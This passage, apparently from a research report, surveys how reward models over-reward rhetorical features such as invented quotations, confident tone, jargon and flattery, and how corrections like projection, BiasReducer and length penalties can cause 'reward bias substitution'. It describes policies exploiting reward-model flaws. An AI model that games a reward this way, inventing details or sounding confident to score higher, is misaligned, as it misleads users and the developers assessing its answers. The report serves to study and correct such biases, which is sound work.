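With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about ±10 percentage points, so a true preference of 55% could easily look like 46% or 64%. The test would detect that preference less than one time in five. But 100 pairs are enough to detect a strong preference, since a win rate of 65% requires only about 85. Collecting three votes on each of the 100 pairs helps, but less than using 300 separate pairs, because all three raters respond to the same quirks of the text.

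A reward model gives the same response the same score every time, but the effect of a device still varies from prompt to prompt. When Wang and colleagues tested one feature on 240 prompts per topic, their margins of error were typically about ±0.3, which implies that individual score gaps had a standard deviation of about 2.4. With that much variation, detecting an average bonus of 1 takes about 45 pairs, and detecting a bonus of 0.20 takes about 1,100. Scoring 1,100 pairs takes little compute, so collecting people's choices is usually the expensive part of a test.

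A researcher who tests twenty devices also needs a stricter significance threshold. At the 5% level, one of the twenty would on average appear to matter even if none did.

### Searching for biases nobody suspected

Counterfactual pairs can only test devices that someone has thought of. Wang and colleagues automated the thinking for Skywork-V2-8B, using language models to propose features and improve on the proposals. For a feature A, they defined two quantities:

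R(A) = the average rise in reward when an answer gains the feature

J(A) = how often an LLM judge prefers the answer with the feature

The feature A counted as a bias if R(A) was above 0 and J(A) was below 0.5, meaning that the reward model favored the feature and the judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, did not. The search therefore had two objectives, a high R(A) and a low J(A).

For each of 20 topics, the researchers generated prompts, collected answers from six language models and scored them. Another language model compared the answers and proposed features associated with high scores. The search then measured R(A) and J(A) for each proposal, kept those with the best combinations of the two, wrote four variations on each and repeated the process. Over five rounds, it tested 320 candidates per topic.

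One line of candidate biases started with minor spelling errors, which lowered the reward by 0.40. Later candidates in that line were repeated words (−0.76), extra spacing between words (+0.91) and finally triple spacing (+0.41). The judge preferred the triple-spaced version only 3% of the time. A person listing likely biases would probably never have thought of triple spacing.

Seventeen candidates, from seven of the topics, passed the search and a manual check. Wang and colleagues tested them on new prompts using three models as rewriters, and required the effect to appear with at least two of them. Ten met this requirement for both the reward model and the judge. The table shows five of the seventeen that involve rhetoric, with the range across the three rewriters.

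| Feature added | Topic of the prompts | Change in reward | Judge preferred it | Confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncited quotation from a named official or agency | Made-up events | +1.10 to +1.29 | 8–18% | Yes |
| Claim to learn continuously | The model's own nature | +0.57 to +0.95 | 11–12% | Yes |
| Explanations of technical terms in brackets | The model's own nature | +1.47 to +2.16 | 26–39% | Yes |
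| Technical vocabulary from psychology | The model's own nature | +0.24 to +2.22 | 21–29% | No |
| "Hope this helps!" at the end | Python debugging | +0.88 to +0.96 | 50% | No |

The rewriter had invented the quotations. In one case, a model asked about a secret change to a video game had replied that it couldn't verify the change, and the rewriter added that the game's developer "stated 'No crossplay changes.'" This result led Wang and colleagues to test invented details in general, and they found that the bias extended beyond quotations. Invented details earned the 2.52-point bonus described in the previous section, which is more than a quarter of the 9.15-point gap between better and worse answers in ordinary pairs.

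A chatbot's claim to learn continuously is a kind of anthropomorphic language, and it is usually false because a chatbot's training normally ends before people use it. The reward model favoured such claims with all three rewriters.

Technical vocabulary from psychology failed because its effect was large with one rewriter and small with the other two. The first rewriter may have changed something else as well. A test with only that rewriter would have shown a strong preference for jargon.

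"Hope this helps!" failed for a different reason. The reward model gave it a clear bonus of about 0.9, but the judge was indifferent, and the search's definition of bias requires the judge to object. The phrase would count as rhetorical bias under this report's definition, because it earns a bonus without adding anything. The search is therefore better at finding harmful devices than ones that merely add nothing.

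Some of the ten confirmed biases are less certain than others. Wang and colleagues compared the original answer with a single rewrite, so side effects shared by all three rewriters could remain. Some additions also made short answers much longer. For one confirmed bias, suggesting a mental health professional to conspiracy theorists in distress, the rewriter turned the 5-word reply "I can't help with that" into an 18-word one. The reward model may have been responding partly to the extra length.

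The search also misses features that are rare in the answers it starts from. Wang and colleagues planted known biases in a reward model and found that the first round of proposals was most likely to include a bias when many of the sampled answers had the relevant feature and many did not. If the six models seldom used metaphors, the search would probably not propose metaphor, even if the reward model scored metaphors highly.

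A bias can also change with the topic of the prompt. Triple spacing raised the reward by 2.37 for prompts about conspiracy theories and lowered it by 3.68 for workplace emails. Averaging over mixed prompts could cancel out these effects and hide a strong bias.

In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) trained a language model to write scoring guidelines in plain English. They rewarded it when an LLM judge that followed the guidelines made the same choices as the reward model. For a reward model trained on the preferences of people similar to ordinary ChatGPT users, the guidelines favoured "warm or confident language" and a tone that confirmed the user's view. For one trained on the choices of people who knew OpenAI's policies well, the guidelines warned against excessive validation.

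The guidelines reproduced about 76% of the first reward model's choices on new pairs. They describe what tends to accompany a high score, so an apparent preference for confident language could be a preference for something else that confident answers share. Sodhi and colleagues also note that the two groups saw different prompts and answers, which could explain some of the contrast. Guidelines like these are a good source of features to test with counterfactual pairs.

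### Auditing the preference data

A developer can look for biases before training a reward model at all. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, developed a method that finds the main differences between paired answers without a list of features to look for. It represents each answer as a list of numbers that captures its meaning and subtracts one answer's list from the other's. A sparse autoencoder, a small neural network, then learns to rebuild these differences from 32 features, using about four for any one pair. A language model reads examples of each feature and describes it in words. The last step estimates how each feature relates to raters' choices:

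P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α + β × feature + γ × difference in length)

The length term does the same job as in Chatbot Arena's style control.

The table shows how much each feature changed an answer's chance of winning, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| PRISM | Asserts definite opinions instead of staying neutral | −8 |
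| PRISM | Neutral, formal tone | +9 |
| Reddit | Definite, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Reddit | Informal language or slang | +7 |
| Community Alignment | Optimistic framing that leaves out criticism | +12 |

Definite wording helped on Reddit but hurt in PRISM, where many questions are about contested values. A developer who combined the two datasets would mix opposite preferences.

The result for slang seems to conflict with the finding by Cheng and colleagues that winning answers in the same Reddit data sounded less human. Length could explain the conflict, because it affects both HumT scores and an answer's chance of winning, and Movva and colleagues adjusted for it. Slang is also only one of the things that make a text sound human.

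This kind of audit also shows which features vary within pairs, and so which preferences a dataset can be used to measure. PRISM's answers came from 21 language models and vary in tone, style and willingness to answer. Community Alignment's answers came from one model prompted to give answers reflecting diverse values, so they vary in content but much less in style. PRISM is therefore better for studying rhetorical preferences.

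The 32 features captured about two-thirds of what a trained reward model could predict about raters' choices. Of 5,000 explanations raters gave for their choices, 60% matched at least one feature active in the pair, compared with 33% for randomly chosen inactive features.

Still, these are correlations in ordinary pairs, with all the problems described earlier. Movva and colleagues also left out questions with correct answers, such as mathematics, so their results don't show whether raters prefer a definite answer when it is wrong. None of the features they highlight concerns metaphor or ease of reading.

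### What the benchmarks leave out

Benchmarks let developers compare reward models on the same pairs. *BIASREDUCER* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) used three that focus on bias. RM-Bench contains correct and incorrect answers in concise, detailed and heavily formatted versions, and its hard portion pairs a plainer correct answer with a more elaborate wrong one. JudgeBiasBench, by Zhou and colleagues, covers 12 kinds of bias. Arena-StyleConflict, which Liu and colleagues built from 140,000 Chatbot Arena votes, contains pairs in which style conflicts with the voter's choice.

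| Benchmark | What it varies | Devices it does not test separately |
|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench | Length and formatting | Metaphor, ease of reading, human-sounding language, confidence |
| JudgeBiasBench | Length, formatting, citations, assertiveness, agreement with the user, emotional tone, specific or technical detail, and five features unrelated to rhetoric | Metaphor, ease of reading, claims to have feelings |
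| Arena-StyleConflict | Style in general | All of them, because it gives one overall score |

Reward models do poorly when style and quality conflict. Liu and colleagues tested five, which chose the better answer 45–60% of the time on the hard portion of RM-Bench and 20–51% of the time on Arena-StyleConflict, where guessing would give 50%. Some votes on Chatbot Arena are careless or a matter of taste, so even an ideal reward model would score below 100% there.

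JudgeBiasBench comes closest to testing rhetorical devices one at a time. Zhou and colleagues started with pairs that people had already judged. For the biases that concern wording, a language model removed the device from the better answer and added it to the worse one. Their measure is the share of correct choices that become wrong:

bias sensitivity rate = (pairs right before the change and wrong after it) / (pairs right before the change)

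For assertiveness, the rate was 6–7% for the two newest Skywork models and 19–28% for the other five reward models. Formatting had a larger effect, at 20–50%, and emotional tone a smaller one, at 5–15%.

These rates exaggerate bias because they ignore changes in the other direction. Across all the biases that apply to reward models, Skywork-V2-8B went from right to wrong on 288 pairs and from wrong to right on 243. Its bias sensitivity rate was 11.4%, but its accuracy fell only from 83.0% to 81.5%, a change that narrowly missed statistical significance. Much of the 11.4% probably comes from pairs the model scored almost equally, where any rewriting would tip the result one way or the other.

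A low rate can also be misleading. In JudgeBiasBench, assertiveness changed just 6.3% of Skywork-V2-8B's correct choices. Yet the same model, which Fein and colleagues call Skywork-Llama-8B, lost 27.1 points of accuracy in their tests when only the correct answer was hedged. The difference is probably due to the answer pairs. JudgeBiasBench's pairs had an average gap of 9.15 points between the two answers, so a more confident tone could seldom reverse their order. Fein and colleagues used very short answers, where the hedge made up most of the text and the only other difference was correctness. A benchmark score therefore depends on how close the pairs are as well as on the strength of the bias. A good score on any fixed set of tests also can't guarantee that a correction has worked, as the next section explains.

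### When the judge shares the bias

The main weakness of many automated tests is that they use a language model in place of human judges. If Claude favors a device as much as the reward model does, J(A) rises above 0.5 and the search by Wang and colleagues discards the candidate. The test is therefore most likely to miss biases that language models share.

JudgeBiasBench has a related problem. After the rewriting, Zhou and colleagues kept a pair only if Gemini 2.5 Pro still preferred the answer that people had originally chosen. This removes pairs in which the rewriting damaged the better answer, but it also removes pairs in which the device swayed Gemini, and those may be the most effective examples of the bias. For assertiveness, 351 of 500 pairs remained, and it is not known how many of the other 149 were removed because the device swayed Gemini.

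LLM judges are probably not neutral about rhetoric. In *Can You Trick the Grader?*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found that persuasive phrasing raised LLM judges' scores for wrong solutions to mathematics problems. The judges that Bharadwaj and colleagues tested preferred flattering answers about 75–85% of the time, whereas people were evenly split.

Questions with known answers avoid the problem. Fein and colleagues needed no judge to decide whether a hedged correct answer should beat a confident wrong one, and they could measure how much the bias reduced accuracy. But people have to judge whether a metaphor about batteries improves an explanation of boosters, because that question has no known answer. The cost of hiring them is modest when the texts are short. At the 60 pence per pair that Hosking and colleagues paid their error-checkers, 780 comparisons would cost about £470.

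## Can the bias be removed without creating another?

Developers can weaken many of a reward model's known biases, often with little effect on its scores on standard tests. But some corrections create the opposite bias, and others lead the policy to exploit a different feature. Tests on a fixed set of answers can miss these failures because they don't show what a policy will write after training against the corrected reward.

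### Retraining on counterfactual pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to break the link between winning answers and features such as jargon by adding training pairs in which the answer with the feature loses. They took pairs from the Skywork dataset in which neither answer had the feature and used GPT-4o to add it to the losing answer. They then fine-tuned existing reward models on a mix of these pairs and ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena.

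The number of added pairs matters. Suppose a dataset has 1,000 pairs in which only one answer contains jargon, and the answer with jargon wins in 544 of them, the same rate as in the Skywork data. Adding 88 pairs in which jargon loses lowers its win rate to 50%. Adding 500 lowers it to 36%, which would teach a reward model to penalise jargon.

Retraining reduced average miscalibration, the rate at which reward models disagreed with most raters, from 39.4% to 32.5%. Average scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Miscalibration fell by 22.8 percentage points for vagueness, 17.1 for jargon and 3.4 for length, but it rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery.

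Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute the two increases to overcorrection. Before retraining, the reward models chose lists about as often as people did and flattering answers less often than people did, but every added pair trained them to score these features lower. The increases amount to only four or five pairs in 100, so they could also be due to chance. Either way, it makes sense to compare a reward model's choices with people's before retraining, and to add pairs only for features that the model overvalues.

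### Removing a direction from the reward model

Fein and colleagues correct a reward model without retraining it. Inside the model, each answer becomes a long list of numbers, h, which the last layer (the reward head) turns into a score. To find the part of h that represents wordiness, the researchers average h over long answers, subtract the average over short ones and scale the result to length 1. This gives a direction, p, which they remove from every answer:

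h′ = h − α × (p · h) × p

The product p · h measures how far h points in the direction p, and α sets how much of that component to remove, with α = 1 removing all of it. To correct several biases at once, the researchers make the directions perpendicular to one another and subtract the component along each.

For example, suppose h has two numbers, the first represents wordiness, and the reward is their sum. A long wrong answer with h = (3, 4) scores 7 and beats a short correct one with h = (1, 5), which scores 6. Removing the first number leaves scores of 4 and 5, so the correct answer scores higher.

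Fein and colleagues tested the method on school maths questions. For each question, a language model wrote a wrong answer, averaging 184 words, and a correct one, averaging 171, and then expanded the correct one to an average of 477. The table shows how often each reward model preferred the correct answer to the wrong one, before and after the correction.

| Reward model | Short correct answer, before | Short correct answer, after | Long correct answer, before | Long correct answer, after |
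|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 45.8% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 78.9% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 81.9% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 75.3% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa, the oldest model, picked out long correct answers by their length, and did no better than chance without that clue. The four newer models had the opposite bias, and often preferred a wrong answer to a correct but wordy one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can overcorrect. Length was probably the main cause of the newer models' lost accuracy, since the projection recovered most of it for three of the four, though the expanded answers may also have contained new mistakes.

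The same method nearly eliminated the penalty for hedging. After the correction, hedging a correct answer changed the four newer models' accuracy by less than 2 percentage points. The method also reduced the models' preference for options in certain positions in a list, though not significantly for every model.

Removing a direction can also remove useful information. Fein and colleagues tried to make reward models prefer high stated confidence only when an answer was correct. For Skywork-Qwen-8B, the correlation between preferred confidence and correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at α = 1, but fell to 0.01 at α = 1.5. For Skywork-Llama-8B, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13 at α = 1.

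Correcting for length, position and both kinds of confidence together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 from 70.1% to 69.3%. Fein and colleagues counted any loss clearly smaller than 5 points as acceptable, which is generous, since about 5 points separated the top five models on the leaderboard.

### Agreement and familiar styles

The projection failed on the bias towards agreeing with the user. When a user suggested a wrong answer, the five reward models preferred it 24–63% of the time, even on questions where they picked the right answer without the suggestion. Removing the direction for agreement made Skywork-Qwen-8B accept fewer wrong suggestions on a set of reasoning questions (16.0% instead of 36.5%). But on questions it would otherwise have got wrong, it also accepted far fewer correct suggestions (16.8% instead of 57.0%). On maths questions, AllenAI-Llama-8B accepted more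 wrong suggestions and fewer correct ones.

This is understandable, because a user's suggestion can be good evidence. The direction separates agreement from disagreement, but it barely distinguishes agreeing with a user who is right from agreeing with one who is wrong.

Fein and colleagues also found that reward models respond to the writing styles of particular language models. For ten language models, they measured how typical each of 4,800 answers was of each model's writing:

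style score = log probability per byte under this model − median of the same measure under the other nine

The reward models' scores correlated weakly with these style scores. The average strength was about 0.1, but it reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual language models. A policy could therefore earn a higher reward because its phrasing is familiar to the reward model. Fein and colleagues argue that no single projection can fix this, because style is entangled with content and can affect the reward differently depending on the prompt.

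### Choosing corrections for each dataset

In September 2026, Liu and colleagues introduced BiasReducer, which leaves h alone and edits the reward head. The head is a list of weights, w, and the edit reduces the weight on a direction C:

w′ = w − λ × (w · C) / (C · C) × C

When C and p point the same way, setting λ = 1 gives every answer the same score as Fein's projection with α = 1. The methods differ in how they choose the direction and the strength. BiasReducer trains a small network to detect attributes such as length, formatting, confidence and sycophancy. For each attribute, C is the covariance between h and the network's measure of that attribute. BiasReducer then picks the λ that changes rewards most while keeping any drop in accuracy on held-out preference pairs within a set limit.

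For a new dataset, BiasReducer ranks the attributes by how strongly rewards vary with them and by how much each edit would change the scores. It needs answers and their rewards, but not human preference labels. The table gives average accuracy over five reward models for the version that combines several edits.

| Benchmark | Original | Better of two retraining methods | BiasReducer | Gain over original |
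|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, hard portion | 52.5% | 56.7% | 60.8% | 8.3 points |
| Arena-StyleConflict | 32.8% | 37.6% | 50.8% | 18.0 points |
| JudgeBiasBench | 67.0% | 71.6% | 73.9% | 6.9 points |

The largest gain only raises accuracy to the level of guessing. All three benchmarks rely heavily on pairs in which the worse answer has the more attractive style. A reward model that had learned to penalize that style would also do well on these pairs, so the gains could include some overcorrection. The limit on lost accuracy partly protects against this.

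### A length penalty that changed more than length

Lamparth and colleagues use the term *reward bias substitution* for what happens when removing one bias makes training exploit another feature instead. To demonstrate it, they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, against Skywork-V2-8B with a penalty for length:

penalised reward = reward − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

The 12 runs covered λ = 0, 4 and 8, with four random seeds for each value. At λ = 8, an extra 100 tokens lowers the score by 8 points, nearly as much as the average gap between better and worse answers in ordinary pairs.

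| Measure | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence on trivia | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher stated confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |

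The penalty shortened answers as intended. But on open questions, the model also became less accurate and slightly more confident. Training without the penalty had neither effect. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew by 19 percentage points, 15 of which came from the fall in accuracy. A developer who checked only length and multiple-choice accuracy would have missed the problem.

One likely reason is that hedges use tokens and the reward model already gives them lower scores, so dropping a hedge now raises the reward in two ways. Lamparth and colleagues did not test this directly. Shorter answers might also be less accurate because the model does less reasoning before answering.

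The experiment used one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Results also varied a good deal between runs, and the 95% confidence interval for trivia accuracy at λ = 8 is 29% to 52%. At λ = 4, the changes in accuracy and confidence could be due to chance.

### Why a fixed test set cannot tell

Any score on a fixed test set depends on how the reward model rates answers that already exist. Training produces new answers, which depend on how features correlate in the policy's own writing.

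A simplified version of the argument by Lamparth and colleagues makes this concrete. Suppose a reward model gives a bonus b for length, and a developer removes it. If the features of the policy's answers are normally distributed, the ideal result of reinforcement learning gives

change in average confidence = −β × b × Cov(length, confidence)

As before, β measures how hard training pushes. Cov is the covariance between length and confidence in the starting policy's answers, which is negative if longer answers tend to sound less confident. In that case, removing the length bonus raises confidence. Replacing confidence with accuracy in the formula gives the change in accuracy.

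The table shows four starting policies, with β × b = 1 and a standard deviation of 1 for every feature.

| Cov(length, confidence) | Cov(length, accuracy) | Change in confidence | Change in accuracy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.3 | 0 | +0.3 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.3 | +0.5 | +0.3 | Better answers, but a new bias |
| −0.5 | +0.3 | +0.5 | −0.3 | Bias substitution |
| 0 | +0.3 | 0 | −0.3 | Overcorrection |

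The reward model, the correction and the test set are the same in all four cases, so the test scores are too. Adding a sycophancy section to the test wouldn't help, nor would knowing the true quality of every test answer, because neither shows how the policy writes. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only from a fixed set of answers can distinguish these four results.

Features are correlated in real answers. The same researchers analysed 14,375 replies from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than those that did not. A length penalty could therefore encourage agreement, although sycophancy did not change significantly in their training experiment.

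Tests that only rank answers also can't detect changes in the scale of the rewards. If a correction halves every reward, the ranking stays the same, but the rewards have only half as much weight in reinforcement learning.

### Testing the answers that training produces

A developer can tell the four results apart by testing the reward model as it will be used in practice. The developer trains a policy, or runs best-of-N selection, once with the original reward model and once with the corrected one, then compares the two sets of answers on true quality and on features the correction did not target. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and repeating the test with starting models from different families.

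The test can rule out substitution only among the features it measures. It also needs a good measure of true quality, which exists for trivia but not for most open-ended writing. Fixed tests still help find biases and give some indication of how a reward model will perform. In one experiment with ten reward models, cited by Lamparth and colleagues, accuracy on RewardBench correlated at 0.75 with results under best-of-N selection and at 0.61 with results under reinforcement learning.

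*Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) estimates the average reward for answers of each length and subtracts it from each answer's score. This raised accuracy on RewardBench by an average of 3.11 points across 33 reward models.

Lamparth and colleagues then applied the method to five reward models that each chose among 64 answers to a prompt. When answers to all the general prompts were pooled, the average strength of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same prompt, the only ones best-of-N selection compares, it rose from 0.10 to 0.12. Three of the five models switched from favouring longer answers to favouring shorter ones. On maths questions, the accuracy of AllenAI-Llama-8B's selections fell by 3.6 points, while the other four models' accuracy changed by less than a point.

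A correlation between length and reward across prompts can be misleading. Requests for essays might get both longer answers and higher rewards than questions that ask for a calendar date, even if the reward model ignores length when it compares two essays. Subtracting the average reward for each length would then penalise the longer essay.

Fein's projection did better in the same test. It weakened the correlation within prompts for all five models and improved the selected answers for four of them. For the fifth, AllenAI-Llama-8B, the corrected model's selections won only 46.2% of comparisons with the original's. Fein and Lamparth co-wrote both papers, so this isn't an independent check.

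Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to show success. Five had worse results in at least one setting, two of them only in the new test. Twelve reported better answers after training or selection, but did not check enough other features to rule out that one bias had replaced another. The other 13 did not measure or isolate the effect on new answers. The standard of evidence is demanding, and many of these corrections may have worked.

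BiasReducer, which the survey does not cover, comes closer to meeting it. Liu and colleagues trained each of two small policies twice, once with the original version of a reward model and once with the edited version, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged the results. With the edited version, Qwen3-4B's answers averaged 285 words instead of 331, and their quality rose from 4.29 to 4.53 out of 10. Llama-3.2-3B's answers also became shorter, with no change in quality. Both policies became less sycophantic. But the main results do not cover factual accuracy or stated confidence, the two measures that got worse under the length penalty.

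### Changing how people rate answers

Developers can also try to collect better judgments. This wouldn't remove preferences that come from the base model, and a new rating procedure could introduce its own biases, so it needs the same kind of test.

Raters could score accuracy and style separately, much as Mao and colleagues suggested for translations. HelpSteer, a dataset that Lamparth and colleagues discuss, has separate ratings for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, though the ratings are still correlated. Its developers compared a model trained on the ratings with models trained by other methods, so their results do not isolate the benefit of rating each quality separately.

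Asking raters separate questions doesn't guarantee independent answers. In an experiment by Hosking and colleagues, a confident tone swayed even the people checking for errors, so a reward based on such people's accuracy ratings would partly reward confidence. Asking about accuracy first may help, since checking for errors made people in that study give them more weight when scoring quality.

Developers must also decide how much each score counts. Lamparth and colleagues describe another experiment, which used separate reward models for relevance, factuality and completeness. Giving relevance more weight made answers shorter and lowered their factuality and completeness scores.

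More time and better tools should help raters catch errors, but the evidence is indirect. Wen and colleagues gave all their readers the same short time limit, so their study does not show how much a longer one would have helped. Tools alone are probably not enough, since Hosking's error-checkers could look facts up online and still missed most of the errors.

The annotators for Skywork-Reward-V2 could consult fact-checks, but the three resulting reward models that Fein and colleagues tested still penalised hedging. The penalty might have been larger without the fact-checks, but a test of the finished models can't show whether it would have been.

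Full fact-checking by professionals is too expensive for most preference data. A cheaper option is to combine Bharadwaj's method with questions whose answers are already known. A developer could then add pairs, without a rater, in which a hedged correct answer is labeled better than a confident wrong one. This would work for arithmetic and trivia, but not for advice or explanations where correctness is a matter of degree.

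Expert raters know more, but may have stylistic preferences of their own. Results from Miletić and Falk and from Sodhi and colleagues give some hope that polish and validation sway experts less, but Oppenheimer warned that experts may favour jargon.

None of these studies gave experts and non-experts the same answers to judge. A fairer comparison would give doctors and ordinary raters the same counterfactual pairs, such as the plain and technical sentences about exercise. The doctors might notice that "hemodynamic homeostasis" adds nothing, or they might prefer the technical sentence because they talk that way at work.
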